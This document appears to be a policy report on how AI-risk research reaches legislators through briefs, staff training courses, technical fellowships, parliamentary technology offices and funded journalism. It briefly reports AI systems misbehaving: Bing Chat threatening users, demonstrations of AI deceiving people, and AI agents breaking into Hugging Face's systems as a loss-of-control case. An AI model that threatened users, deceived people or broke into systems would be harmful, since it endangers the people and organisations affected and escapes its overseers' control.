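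They divided the life of an AI system into design and training, first use, and gradual spread through society, and looked for ways to reduce risk at each stage. They wanted the government to rule out autonomous AI agents in critical infrastructure, and gave the power supply and the nuclear deterrent as examples of functions that humans must control. They were vaguer about regulation, asking policymakers to "explore" licensing, registration and legal liability, which a minister can agree to do without changing anything.

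Janjeva and colleagues warned that further delay would lead either to widespread harm or to so much fear that Britain missed the benefits of AI. They also thought that disagreement among experts would let the loudest voices, often from industry, set the agenda. At the summit that November, the government launched what is now the AI Security Institute, which fits their call for better information about AI development. But ministers had set up a taskforce with a similar purpose before the brief appeared, so the brief deserves little of the credit. More than two years later, the House of Lords Library noted that Britain still had no AI-specific legislation.

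Personal contact probably helps a brief get noticed. In the debate on a moratorium, Lord Stevenson referred the minister to a publication by a Glasgow University research centre with which he had recently discussed the subject. Westminster Brief's *AI Safety* records an MP opening a Commons debate by thanking two people from the campaign group PauseAI for their help and encouraging all MPs to read the briefing the group had sent them.

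### How much evidence is enough?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can become a way to delay regulation. It first describes how the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the failure. Researchers also prefer questions that are easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, made nine successful flights before the one that killed its crew. Much AI research also comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or depends on their money.

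Other industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues print three passages with the subjects blanked out and ask readers to guess which is which. The passages come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter against SB 1047, and they are hard to tell apart.

Their solution distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, outside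 risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they credited Britain with only one, its AI Security Institute. California later adopted several of the 15 through SB 53.

They also quote people who want governments to wait before regulating AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, think estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AGI are meaningless when there are no past cases to calibrate them, and do not want governments to act on speculation. Martin Casado, a technology investor, would keep existing rules until researchers know what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. A group of 17 academics led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford wants strong evidence of risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Waiting also has a practical advantage, because an early law may be based on the wrong measure.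 For example, a rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing power could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

The comparison with tobacco has two weaknesses. By 1965 researchers had studied the deaths of many smokers, whereas nobody has data on superintelligence. The historical cases are also ones in which the warnings proved right. But the argument for process rules doesn't depend on the comparison, and Bommasani's group also favours incident reporting and a registry, though it doesn't say what regulators should do about them. The main disagreement is over stronger measures such as licences and bans. Casper and colleagues offer little support for a ban on superintelligence, since they accept that ignorance can justify postponing such measures.

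Casper, Kapoor and Bommasani all helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report. They might have found this much harder if the report had been required to recommend policies.

### Should a conference lead the search for consensus?

The International AI Safety Report gathers evidence and notes where experts already agree. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) points out that nobody has the job of getting experts to agree on more, and proposes giving that job to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024.

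The model for these assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists argue in working groups until they agree, instead of voting, and record any dissent that remains. They use standard terms to show how certain they are. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Governments find it hard to disown a text they have edited. The AI report gives them no such role, which protects its writers but may also have made it easier for the United States to withhold its signature.

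Bommasani suggests starting with three inexpensive trials: a working group that meets all year, a special track for papers that try to build consensus, and debates at the conference with surveys of researchers before and after. These would address technical questions that people drafting bills need answered, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and how a law should decide which models it covers. The July 2025 version of SB 53, for example, applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and researchers disagree about how well such thresholds track risk. If researchers agreed on an answer, staffers would not have to choose between experts.

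Some researchers will object that policy is not the conference's business, or that they disagree too much to reach consensus. Bommasani replies that the conference has always widened its scope, that climate scientists once disagreed fiercely too, and that people with opposite views of the danger can still agree on how to measure it. Industry influence is a harder problem, because AI companies provide much of the conference's funding and many of its attendees. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this influence as it already manages conflicts of interest in peer review.

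Consensus also has a drawback. Critics of the IPCC think the search for agreement led it to play down extreme possibilities, and AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A similar process for AI might give legislators good advice about testing models but very little about the risk of extinction.

Since Bommasani wrote the proposal, the United Nations has set up its own scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members and is co-chaired by Bengio. The panel's first annual report, presented in the summer of 2026, returned to the evidence dilemma, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

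### Timing, format and length

Ashcraft, Quinn and Brownson (2020), in *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, looked for studies of how research reaches American policymakers. They screened 5,225 titles and kept 27 studies, two-thirds of them purely qualitative, such as interviews and case studies. The studies covered health, education and other social policy but not AI.

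The advice on timing is to start early, if possible by involving policymakers while planning the research, because a policymaker may have only weeks or months to take up an issue and a study can easily come too late. The Lords Library avoids this problem by writing for a debate with a fixed date. The International AI Safety Report comes out on its own schedule, so it is partly luck whether it appears when policymakers can use it.

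The best format depends on the reader. One study tested four versions of a policy brief about breast cancer screening with state policymakers. The policymakers found all four clear and credible, but staff were more likely to use and share the versions built around a story, and legislators the ones built around statistics. In another study, legislators were more likely to read printed material, while staffers preferred to read online. That study is from 2002, however, and younger policymakers were already much keener on reading electronically.

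Ashcraft and colleagues found much less about length. They reviewed some projects that used one-page summaries, but report no comparison of short and long documents on the same subject. The common advice to bring a single page is therefore based mainly on the experience of people like Orpheus. Randomised trials of emailed fact sheets could test that advice more reliably than interviews.

Two of the studies advise researchers to present their findings without recommending any action, so that politicians of different views will trust them. This supports the choice Bengio's team made. But the California experts did make recommendations, and legislators turned several into law. Newsom had asked for their advice, which probably made it easier for politicians to accept. Researchers who send an unrequested brief may do better to leave recommendations out.

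## What do training courses and resident experts add?

A staffer who doesn't understand a report on AI often has nobody in the office to ask. Training courses try to teach staff enough to judge such reports for themselves. Fellowship programmes place someone who already knows the technology in an office, usually for a year, and a few legislatures employ technical experts permanently.

### Three days at Stanford

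The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has run a boot camp on AI for congressional staff since 2022. It takes mid-level and senior staff from both chambers and pays for their flights, lodging and meals, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026).

Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 classroom sessions, most an hour long, for the course held from 10 to 12 August 2026. On the first day, staff learned about training data, chips and governance, and heard an economist talk about automation over dinner. Later sessions covered health care, schools, energy, national security and the law, and staff visited a robotics centre and a national laboratory. Only one session, an hour on making AI safe and robust, had "risk" in its title, though another hour near the end dealt with AI agents. A staffer would learn far more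 about AI in general than a private briefing could teach, but might hear less about loss of control than ControlAI covers in 45 minutes.

The programme has biographies of 24 staffers. Nineteen worked directly for voting members of Congress, of whom there are 535, and the other five worked for committees or party groups. Earlier classes were about as small. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* used travel disclosures to count 24 staffers in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, split almost evenly between the parties each year.

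Some of the 2026 class were well placed to use what they learned. One was the aide who handles AI for Jay Obernolte, the co-author of the draft federal framework. Another was a lawyer for Josh Hawley who had a particular interest in AI alignment and control and attended seven weeks before Hawley's hearing on rogue AI. These two already followed the subject closely, so the course probably just added detail. It may have taught more to classmates who mainly worked on health or energy.

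The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation provided most of the money for the 2023 course, according to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, and the policy director at HAI said the division took no corporate funding. The speakers have still included company leaders. Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke at dinner in 2026, and one of the two speakers at the closing event, a former president of Stanford, chairs Google's parent company. Stanford also has its own interest in federal research funding. In their welcome note, the organisers told staff that American leadership in AI depends on sustained investment in academic research, and the class included two people from the committees that decide federal spending.

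Industry also runs trips for aides. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit linked to a technology trade association, flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days of site tours and meetings with executives of companies such as Nvidia, Google and Dell (Shaw, 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*). Four days after the aides got home, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft, which would stop states from making new AI rules for three years, as the industry wanted. The draft is 269 pages, too long to have been written in four days, so the trip can't have shaped much of it. But the group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, who would help to revise the draft. Stanford's speakers are far more varied, though they also include people from Nvidia.

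Other universities teach in Washington, which saves on airfare. Johns Hopkins gathered about 50 staffers there for a day in July 2024, and Princeton held similar sessions that spring, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024).

### A course for conservatives

The Foundation for American Innovation, where Samuel Hammond works, runs a part-time course for conservatives called the *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*. It had places for 20 people over eight weeks in the summer of 2026. Fellows attend a 90-minute lunch or dinner session each week, go on a weekend retreat and write a two-page policy memo with a mentor's help. Everything is free, and fellows can receive $1,500 if their employer's ethics office allows it. The fellowship's web pages do not name its donors.

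Only 15 of the 38 fellows and alumni on the Foundation's list worked in Congress, three of them on the Senate Commerce Committee. Most of the others worked for think tanks, federal agencies or companies. Some people also take more than one course, so adding up the places on each course overstates how many people the courses have taught. For example, an aide to Representative Bob Latta took the Foundation's course in 2025 and Stanford's in 2026.

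The Foundation for American Innovation has renamed the course the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* for winter 2027. Its six topics are the same except that "SI" replaces "AI", and they include energy, competition with China and the labour market. The "Safety & Family" topic is about children. Oddly for a course on superintelligence, no session is devoted to loss of control, though fellows may well discuss it in the introductory session.

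Hammond thinks technical talent is especially scarce on the right, and a conservative staffer may find it easier to ask basic questions among political allies, but participants may then all share the same blind spots. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, runs a *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* that is open to House and Senate policy staff generally. R Street describes its perspective as balanced, but most think tanks would describe themselves that way.

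### Demonstrations and crisis exercises

Legislators can also watch a demonstration of an AI system instead of relying on an expert's description. Senator Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing with a recording of software imitating his voice and reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The evening before, Sam Altman had shown ChatGPT to about 60 House members at a dinner.

The Center for AI Policy used the same method to show danger. It invited AI safety teams from across the country to an AI Demo Day, where they demonstrated some of the risks to staffers and to members such as Representative Bill Foster. The audience at such an event can ask a team to repeat a demonstration with a different name or question, which is a better check than a slide show allows. But the presenters choose what to show, and a system that deceives someone once in a demonstration may do so very rarely in ordinary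 use. Nobody can demonstrate superintelligence, so the audience still has to reason from a small example to a much larger danger.

In a scenario exercise, officials play out a crisis. An organiser describes the situation, each team decides what its government, agency or company would do, and the organiser then tells them the result. After several rounds, everyone discusses what went wrong. In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 people from government and industry practised responding to a security incident involving an AI system. The agency later drew on the exercise for a guide to sharing information about such incidents.

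*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game whose designers include Shahar Avin of Cambridge, covers developments further in the future. Players represent governments and companies competing to build very powerful AI. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years reported that races between the teams were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. The games may have gone this way because a real crisis would too, or because the designers already worried about a race when they wrote the rules.

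These exercises were mainly for officials and other decision-makers, not legislators. In the closest well-known example from Congress, members of a House committee on competition with China played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in April 2023. A month later the committee adopted ten recommendations for deterring an invasion. Its chairman already wanted to arm Taiwan faster, so the game may have been more useful for persuading his colleagues.

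None of the organisers of these courses, demonstrations and games appears to have published a test of what participants knew before and afterwards. VentureBeat's *The Stanford University boot camp teaching Congress about AI* reports that Stanford's informal aim in 2023 was to move staff from a three to a five, but Stanford has reported no scores. A short quiz on the first morning and the last afternoon would measure learning at almost no cost, though it would not show whether anyone used the knowledge at work.

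### How an engineer gets a desk in Congress

TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, both nonprofits, pay technical experts to work as staff. The host office gets their help free.

TechCongress brought 16 fellows to Washington in January 2026 for a year (TechCongress, 2026). They spent three weeks learning how to write a memo, plan a hearing and navigate the committees. They then met interested staffers at an event on Capitol Hill and interviewed with offices in February and March. Equal numbers of fellows work for each party. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists a cryptographer from LinkedIn who joined the office of Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and an engineer who joined the Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee after working on detecting irregular heartbeats.

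Horizon places people in federal agencies and think tanks as well as Congress. Applicants don't need policy experience. They answer written questions, have interviews and do a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, mostly online, and then approach the offices they want to work for, with introductions from Horizon. Applications for the 2027 fellowship closed in August 2026 and most fellows will start the following summer, so an office that wants help with a bill this winter will have to find it elsewhere.

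Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that fellows' pay should be high enough not to deter engineers, but not so high that it attracts people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. Most fellows then earned $105,000. For 2027 the figure is $130,000, plus $17,000 for benefits, and a new senior grade starts at $190,000. Junior fellows earn $78,000 but can work only at think tanks.

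Once in an office, fellows do much the same work as other staffers. They research issues, draft letters and prepare members for hearings, and a TechCongress fellow reports to a senior staffer, according to a TechCongress job notice (2026). Working inside the office gives them a large advantage over visiting experts. When someone inserts a bad definition into a draft, a fellow is there and knows which colleague has to approve the change, while an outside briefer may not see the draft until it is public.

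The disadvantage is that fellows leave. TechCongress has placed more than 130 people, and 35 of them became full-time congressional staff. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs, but that figure includes agency jobs and may include think tank jobs, so it doesn't show that Horizon is better than TechCongress at keeping people in Congress. Donors have had to rely partly on fellows' own accounts. All the fellows interviewed for Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review for donors, felt the programme had influenced their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge still thought it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. People who apply for a policy fellowship were also presumably considering a policy career already.

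### Who pays the fellows?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had paid to start Horizon, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators leading work on AI laws with Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Blumenthal, who was then proposing to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay such fellows' salaries.

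Critics quoted by Politico feared that the fellows would direct Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately. They also saw a link to the industry, because Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Two months later Politico reported a more direct link, with Google, Microsoft and other companies helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

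The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* criticized Horizon on different grounds in 2025, focusing on its links to effective altruism. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many fear an AI catastrophe. The couple behind Open Philanthropy also run Good Ventures, which gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Many effective altruists want to limit exports of advanced chips to China, and the newspaper found two Horizon fellows who had worked on export controls. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for such chips. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

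The newspaper also quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who said the AI industry was inserting its staffers into Congress and called this a conflict of interest. Export controls are poor evidence for that charge because they reduce chipmakers' sales. They fit better with the newspaper's own suspicion that a foundation with strong views on AI was helping to staff the offices that write AI policy.

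Zwetsloot responds that Horizon takes no policy positions, leaves fellows' work to the host office and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Horizon also says it does not screen applicants for ideology. By the time of the Examiner's article, it had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments or heavy regulation.

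These replies are fairly convincing that donors don't give fellows orders, but donors may not need to. If people who know a lot about AI tend to worry about it more than the average staffer, paying for more of them will make Congress more worried, even if every fellow is fair. Donors also choose which subjects get fellows. Most of Horizon's early fellows, for example, worked on AI or biotechnology.

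The host office is the main safeguard, since it interviews the fellow and can ignore the fellow's advice. This safeguard is weakest in the offices that most need a fellow, because nobody else there knows enough to notice a slanted memo. Nobody seems to have compared the bills and votes of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that did not.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, broadly approves of privately funded fellowships but asked Transformer why Congress relies on them for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself." Zwetsloot largely agrees and told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships were too small to be a long-term solution by themselves.

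### Experts on the legislature's own payroll

Congress once employed its own experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972, and the office opened in 1974, which *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) gives as its founding date. Committee leaders requested studies on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. A board of 12 legislators, split equally between the parties, had to approve each report. The requesting committee got the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary.

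The office produced about 750 reports before it closed in 1995, or roughly 33 a year. Its budget at the end was $22 million a year, or about $670,000 per report. That is expensive for a document, but staff could also answer quick questions, and a study done for one committee was also useful to others.

| | Office of Technology Assessment | GAO's technology team | UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | Germany's Office of Technology Assessment |
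|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1972–1995 | Since 2019 | Since 1989 | Since 1990 |
| Who oversees it | A board of 12 legislators | The head of GAO, Congress's audit agency | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | The Bundestag's research committee |
| Who does the work | Its own staff, with outside advisers | GAO staff, with outside advisers | Its own staff and visiting researchers | A research institute under contract |
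| Main output | Long assessments that set out options | Long assessments and two-page explainers | Short notes that outside experts review | Long studies and shorter background papers |

The American office was better at depth than speed. Its major assessments often took a year or two, a pace that suited slower-moving subjects such as acid rain better than it would suit AI agents. The German office has shown that a parliamentary body can be quicker. It published a study of generative AI six months after the launch of ChatGPT, one of the first for any parliament, according to Transformer. The British office works faster still on many subjects because its notes are only a few pages long, but they are too short to teach a peer how to audit a model.

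None of these offices can pay what AI companies do. Kosar accepts that they would not attract leading experts, but thinks they could hire people who know much more than the average legislator and can point out what lobbyists have left out. In Britain's executive branch, the AI Security Institute is exempt from the usual limits on civil service pay. An office could also bring in outside specialists for a single study, as the American one did.

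A legislature's own staff would depend on politicians for their salaries rather than on a foundation or a company, and politicians can easily cut an agency whose job is to give unwelcome technical advice. In the 1980s the Office of Technology Assessment published studies that doubted President Reagan's plan for a missile defence system, which some Republicans resented. When Republicans won Congress in 1994 after promising smaller government, the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, closed the office. The new majority was cutting congressional staff generally and some Republicans fought to save the office, so Moran's description of the closure as a blow struck by the conservative movement for ignorance and deference to industry is too simple.

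### Why Congress has not rebuilt its office

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it would only have to fund the office to reopen it. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to do so, but the final budget didn't include the money. A review commissioned by Congress recommended strengthening existing agencies instead, and GAO set up its technology team the same year. Kosar calls the team "better than nothing", but the team gave Congress a reason to think it had dealt with the problem.

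The idea has supporters on the right as well as the left. Kosar and Zach Graves, now of the Foundation for American Innovation, made the case in a 2018 paper. Graves estimates that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year than the $45 million you get by adjusting only for inflation. He also thinks the office would have to change because committees have less power than they did. A new office that answered only to committee chairs would be little use to ordinary members who want to act on AI.

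For $100 million, Congress could instead pay the salaries and benefits of more than 600 people at Horizon's standard rate, enough for more than one per member. These experts would know their offices' needs better than a central agency could. But many would research the same questions separately, and members of opposing parties would lack a shared account of the facts. Committee staff would be a compromise, since they serve several members and already work on the bills.

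Even the higher figure is a tiny share of federal spending. Kosar thinks the real obstacle is that voters believe Congress already has too many staff, so few members will campaign for more. A new office would also take years to prove its worth, and the members who voted for it might have lost their seats by then.

Britain's office got round this by starting small, as a charity with donations from parliamentarians, scientific bodies and industry. Parliament took it over a few years later, once members had seen what it could do. American fellowships could lead to a permanent office in a similar way, but Congress has been accepting free technologists for about a decade and has less reason to hire its own while donors keep paying for them.

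## How do nonprofits and universities inform journalists about AI risk?

Legislators and their staff follow the news to learn what other people will soon ask them about. If a newspaper reports that AI agents have broken into a company's computers, a legislator can expect letters from constituents, calls from local reporters and perhaps a colleague's amendment. One good story can reach every office in a legislature in a morning. But the experts who helped with it can't choose the headline or end the story with a request to legislators.

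### Expert comment on deadline

The UK Science Media Centre is a charity founded in 2002 after alarming coverage of the MMR vaccine and genetically modified crops. When a story breaks, its press officers email scientists who know the subject, collect a few sentences from each and send them to journalists, often within hours. Journals usually let reporters see new papers a few days early if they agree to hold their stories until publication, so the Centre can also gather comments before a study comes out. The Centre normally caps each donor's contribution at 5% of its running costs.

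SciLine, a free American service, does something similar for one reporter at a time. The American Association for the Advancement of Science launched it in 2017. A reporter fills in a form with a question and a deadline, and the staff look for a suitable scientist.

Emailing a few academics for comment works well when experts broadly agree. Five academics who answer a question about vaccine safety will probably say much the same as fifty would. But five answers about the chance that AI causes human extinction may differ from what fifty academics would say, and the reporter cannot tell whether the quotes reflect the field or only the people who replied.

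The Centre has helped to change a law, though not one about AI. In December 2006 the British government proposed to ban research on embryos that combine human and animal material. The Centre ran press briefings where scientists explained the purpose of the research. The government dropped its proposal, and in May 2008 MPs rejected a ban by 336 votes to 176. Williams and Gajevic, who studied the newspaper coverage, described a successful public relations campaign. The press work was only partly responsible, because scientists had also lobbied ministers directly and a Commons committee had taken their side. The Centre would also have found it hard to supply experts neutrally, because nearly all of them wanted MPs to vote the same way.

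Universities and nonprofits also hold background briefings, which explain a subject to reporters who may not have a story yet. The ground rules vary. Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, its reporters can quote someone "on background" without giving a name, but they can't use an off-the-record remark unless they confirm it elsewhere. If an employee of an AI company explains on background how the company tests its models, a legislative staffer who reads the story can't judge how much the unnamed employee knows.

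### Training reporters and paying them

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, pays reporters to cover AI. According to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*, its fellows take a ten-week course on AI and journalism, attend a week-long summit near San Francisco and spend nine months in a newsroom. Like a congressional office that hosts a Horizon fellow, the newsroom doesn't pay the fellow's salary.

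By September 2025 the Tarbell Center had supported more than 50 journalists. It had placed 25 early-career reporters at outlets including Bloomberg, The Guardian, Time and the South China Morning Post, and paid for more than 25 reporting projects, one of them an investigation of a defence company's ambitions in Britain. It reported that 42% of its full-time alumni had gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets. The center also publishes Transformer, which then had about 6,000 subscribers and a target of 40,000. Transformer is written for decision-makers, so it can influence a legislature without a large public audience.

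In October 2026 Tarbell promised at least $10 million by the end of 2027 for whole newsrooms and series. The first two grants were $250,000 for a team at the American broadcaster NPR that covers power and influence, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Tarbell's priorities for the money include coverage of AI companies, lobbying, AI incidents and policy in the US, Britain and the EU.

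The Pulitzer Center, an older nonprofit that funds reporting on neglected subjects, spends less on AI than Tarbell and focuses more on systems already in use. It chose eight AI Accountability Fellows for 2025–2026, including an investigations editor in Nigeria, and in 2024 it set out to train 1,000 journalists in two years. The table compares its fellowship with Tarbell's programmes. The figures come from articles by Roush, including *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (2026); Abu-Fadel's *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (2026); and a funding guide, *Pulitzer Center AI Accountability Fellowships 2026-2027*.

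| Programme | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Tarbell fellowship | $60,000–80,000, or $90,000–110,000 for senior fellows | A year, including nine months in a newsroom |
| Tarbell reporting grant | $1,000–20,000 | Work on a particular story |
| Tarbell institutional grant | Usually $50,000–500,000 | A reporting team, new outlet or series |
| Pulitzer Center AI fellowship | Up to $25,000 | A ten-month investigation |

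Outsiders have little evidence of whether Tarbell's training improves reporting. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who testified at Hawley's hearing on rogue AI, has praised Tarbell's reporters for reading the research before they call and asking about its limitations. His review appears in Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants. He wrote it to recommend a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, so Tarbell reporters who quote him are quoting one of their programme's backers. Tarbell has since returned all the money it raised through Manifund, including that donation, because it objected to someone Manifund had hired.

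### Do the funders shape the coverage?

In the autumn of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, a Tarbell fellow. The Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, was a Tarbell donor. NBC then added a disclosure.

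Manifund records a $150,000 gift from the Institute to Tarbell, under 1% of the roughly $26 million Tarbell has received since 2022. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) supplied 89% of that total. It also paid to start Horizon, and its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz has said publicly that AI could cause extinction. Critics therefore have more reason to ask about Coefficient Giving than about the Institute.

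The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticized Tarbell more broadly. The newspaper reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It also noted that NBC had taken on its fellow a month before announcing large layoffs. Tarbell grew from 7 fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, so any effect on coverage was growing.

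The review would be more convincing if it had compared the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, who also write a lot about safety and regulation. Many of the stories it lists are about deepfakes, cheating at school or data centres' electricity use. Such stories would do little for a donor who wanted the public to worry about superintelligence.

Tarbell replies that it never assigns stories or suggests angles, and that newsrooms edit fellows as they edit anyone else. Abu-Fadel reports that Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. People at three of the host companies told Tani that their own editors were in charge. Tani found that fellows had written favourable stories about AI and critical ones about both Anthropic and OpenAI, but still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with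 a point of view. Semafor, where Tani works, had taken a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement within weeks.

These safeguards address interference in particular stories more than the choice of what to fund. In its appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center says that newsrooms neglect the subject partly because journalists are sceptical about transformative AI and large-scale risks, and that it wants every major newsroom to have reporters who understand those risks. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* tells applicants that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". A programme with these aims will probably attract people who already take the risks seriously, which can influence coverage without a donor intervening in any story. Transformer is more open about this than most publications, since its ethics page says its coverage assumes that AI may soon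 transform society and could pose dangers on that scale.

By September 2026, critics were also linking the funders to Anthropic. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made that argument in the Washington Examiner, and *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (Bolt, 2026) accused TIME of hiding such ties from its readers. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which has generally been friendlier to regulation than its rivals.

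A dispute in November involved a more direct financial interest. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), relaying a report by the American site ZeroHedge, describes a New York Times article about Anthropic's employees, published the day Anthropic priced its initial public offering. Its writer, Jasmine Sun, had received $50,000 earlier in the year from Omidyar Network, whose Anthropic shares were worth over $55 million when trading opened. The article did not mention this. Omidyar Network says its resident journalists have full editorial control, and nobody has produced evidence that it interfered. But readers deciding how far to trust the article would want to know that an Anthropic investor had recently paid its writer.

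American public television has a stricter standard, under which producers should avoid even the appearance that funders influenced a programme. The journalism magazine CJR reports that WNET, a New York station, returned a gift from the Arnold Foundation less than three months after the series it funded began. If newsrooms applied that standard to AI, many would have to give up their fellows, and few could afford to replace them.

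### Company sources and company money

Other critics think AI coverage depends too much on the industry. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute in Oxford examined 760 articles from six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, announcements or other initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT by four years, but reporters still find it hard to avoid relying on the companies, which know most about their own models and have press officers to answer calls.

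Coverage that draws on company sources is not always positive. Roe and Perkins sorted 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 and found that the largest group, more than a third, was about impending danger. Some of the best-known warnings came from people who run AI companies.

A 2025 study by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos examined which AI risks the news covers in 27 countries. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks came fifth of six, ahead of only environmental ones. If donors were trying to fill the news with extinction risk, they had had little success by then. However, the study predates the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face and journalists no longer had to rely on hypothetical examples of loss of control.

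AI companies also give newsrooms money. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) puts OpenAI's cash gifts to American newsrooms over the last few years at $25 million, which is far more than Microsoft or Google has given and close to the total Tarbell has received. In July OpenAI promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). OpenAI's *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms* describes spending on software and on engineers who build AI tools for newsrooms, so most of the money doesn't pay for stories about AI.

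Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, does not think outlets should refuse the money. The worry is that OpenAI treats it as marketing that might also weaken demands for regulation, and that editors who come to rely on it will hesitate to investigate OpenAI. Tofel wants editors to tell readers when money came from an AI company, even if it arrived through another nonprofit. The same rule would suit Tarbell's partners, because readers learn little from the name "Tarbell" unless they also know who funds it.

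Other foundations have different priorities. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a joint fund that lists journalism alongside workers' rights, education and democratic institutions. Any one donor would find it harder to influence a newsroom that had several such funders.

### Does coverage change what legislators work on?

In an experiment published in 2018, Julie Sevenans showed 410 politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel short pieces of information. She told some that the information had come through the media and others that the same information had come in a personal email. The politicians paid more attention when it came through the media. An advocate whose emails to a politician's office go unanswered may therefore do better by getting the same facts into a newspaper.

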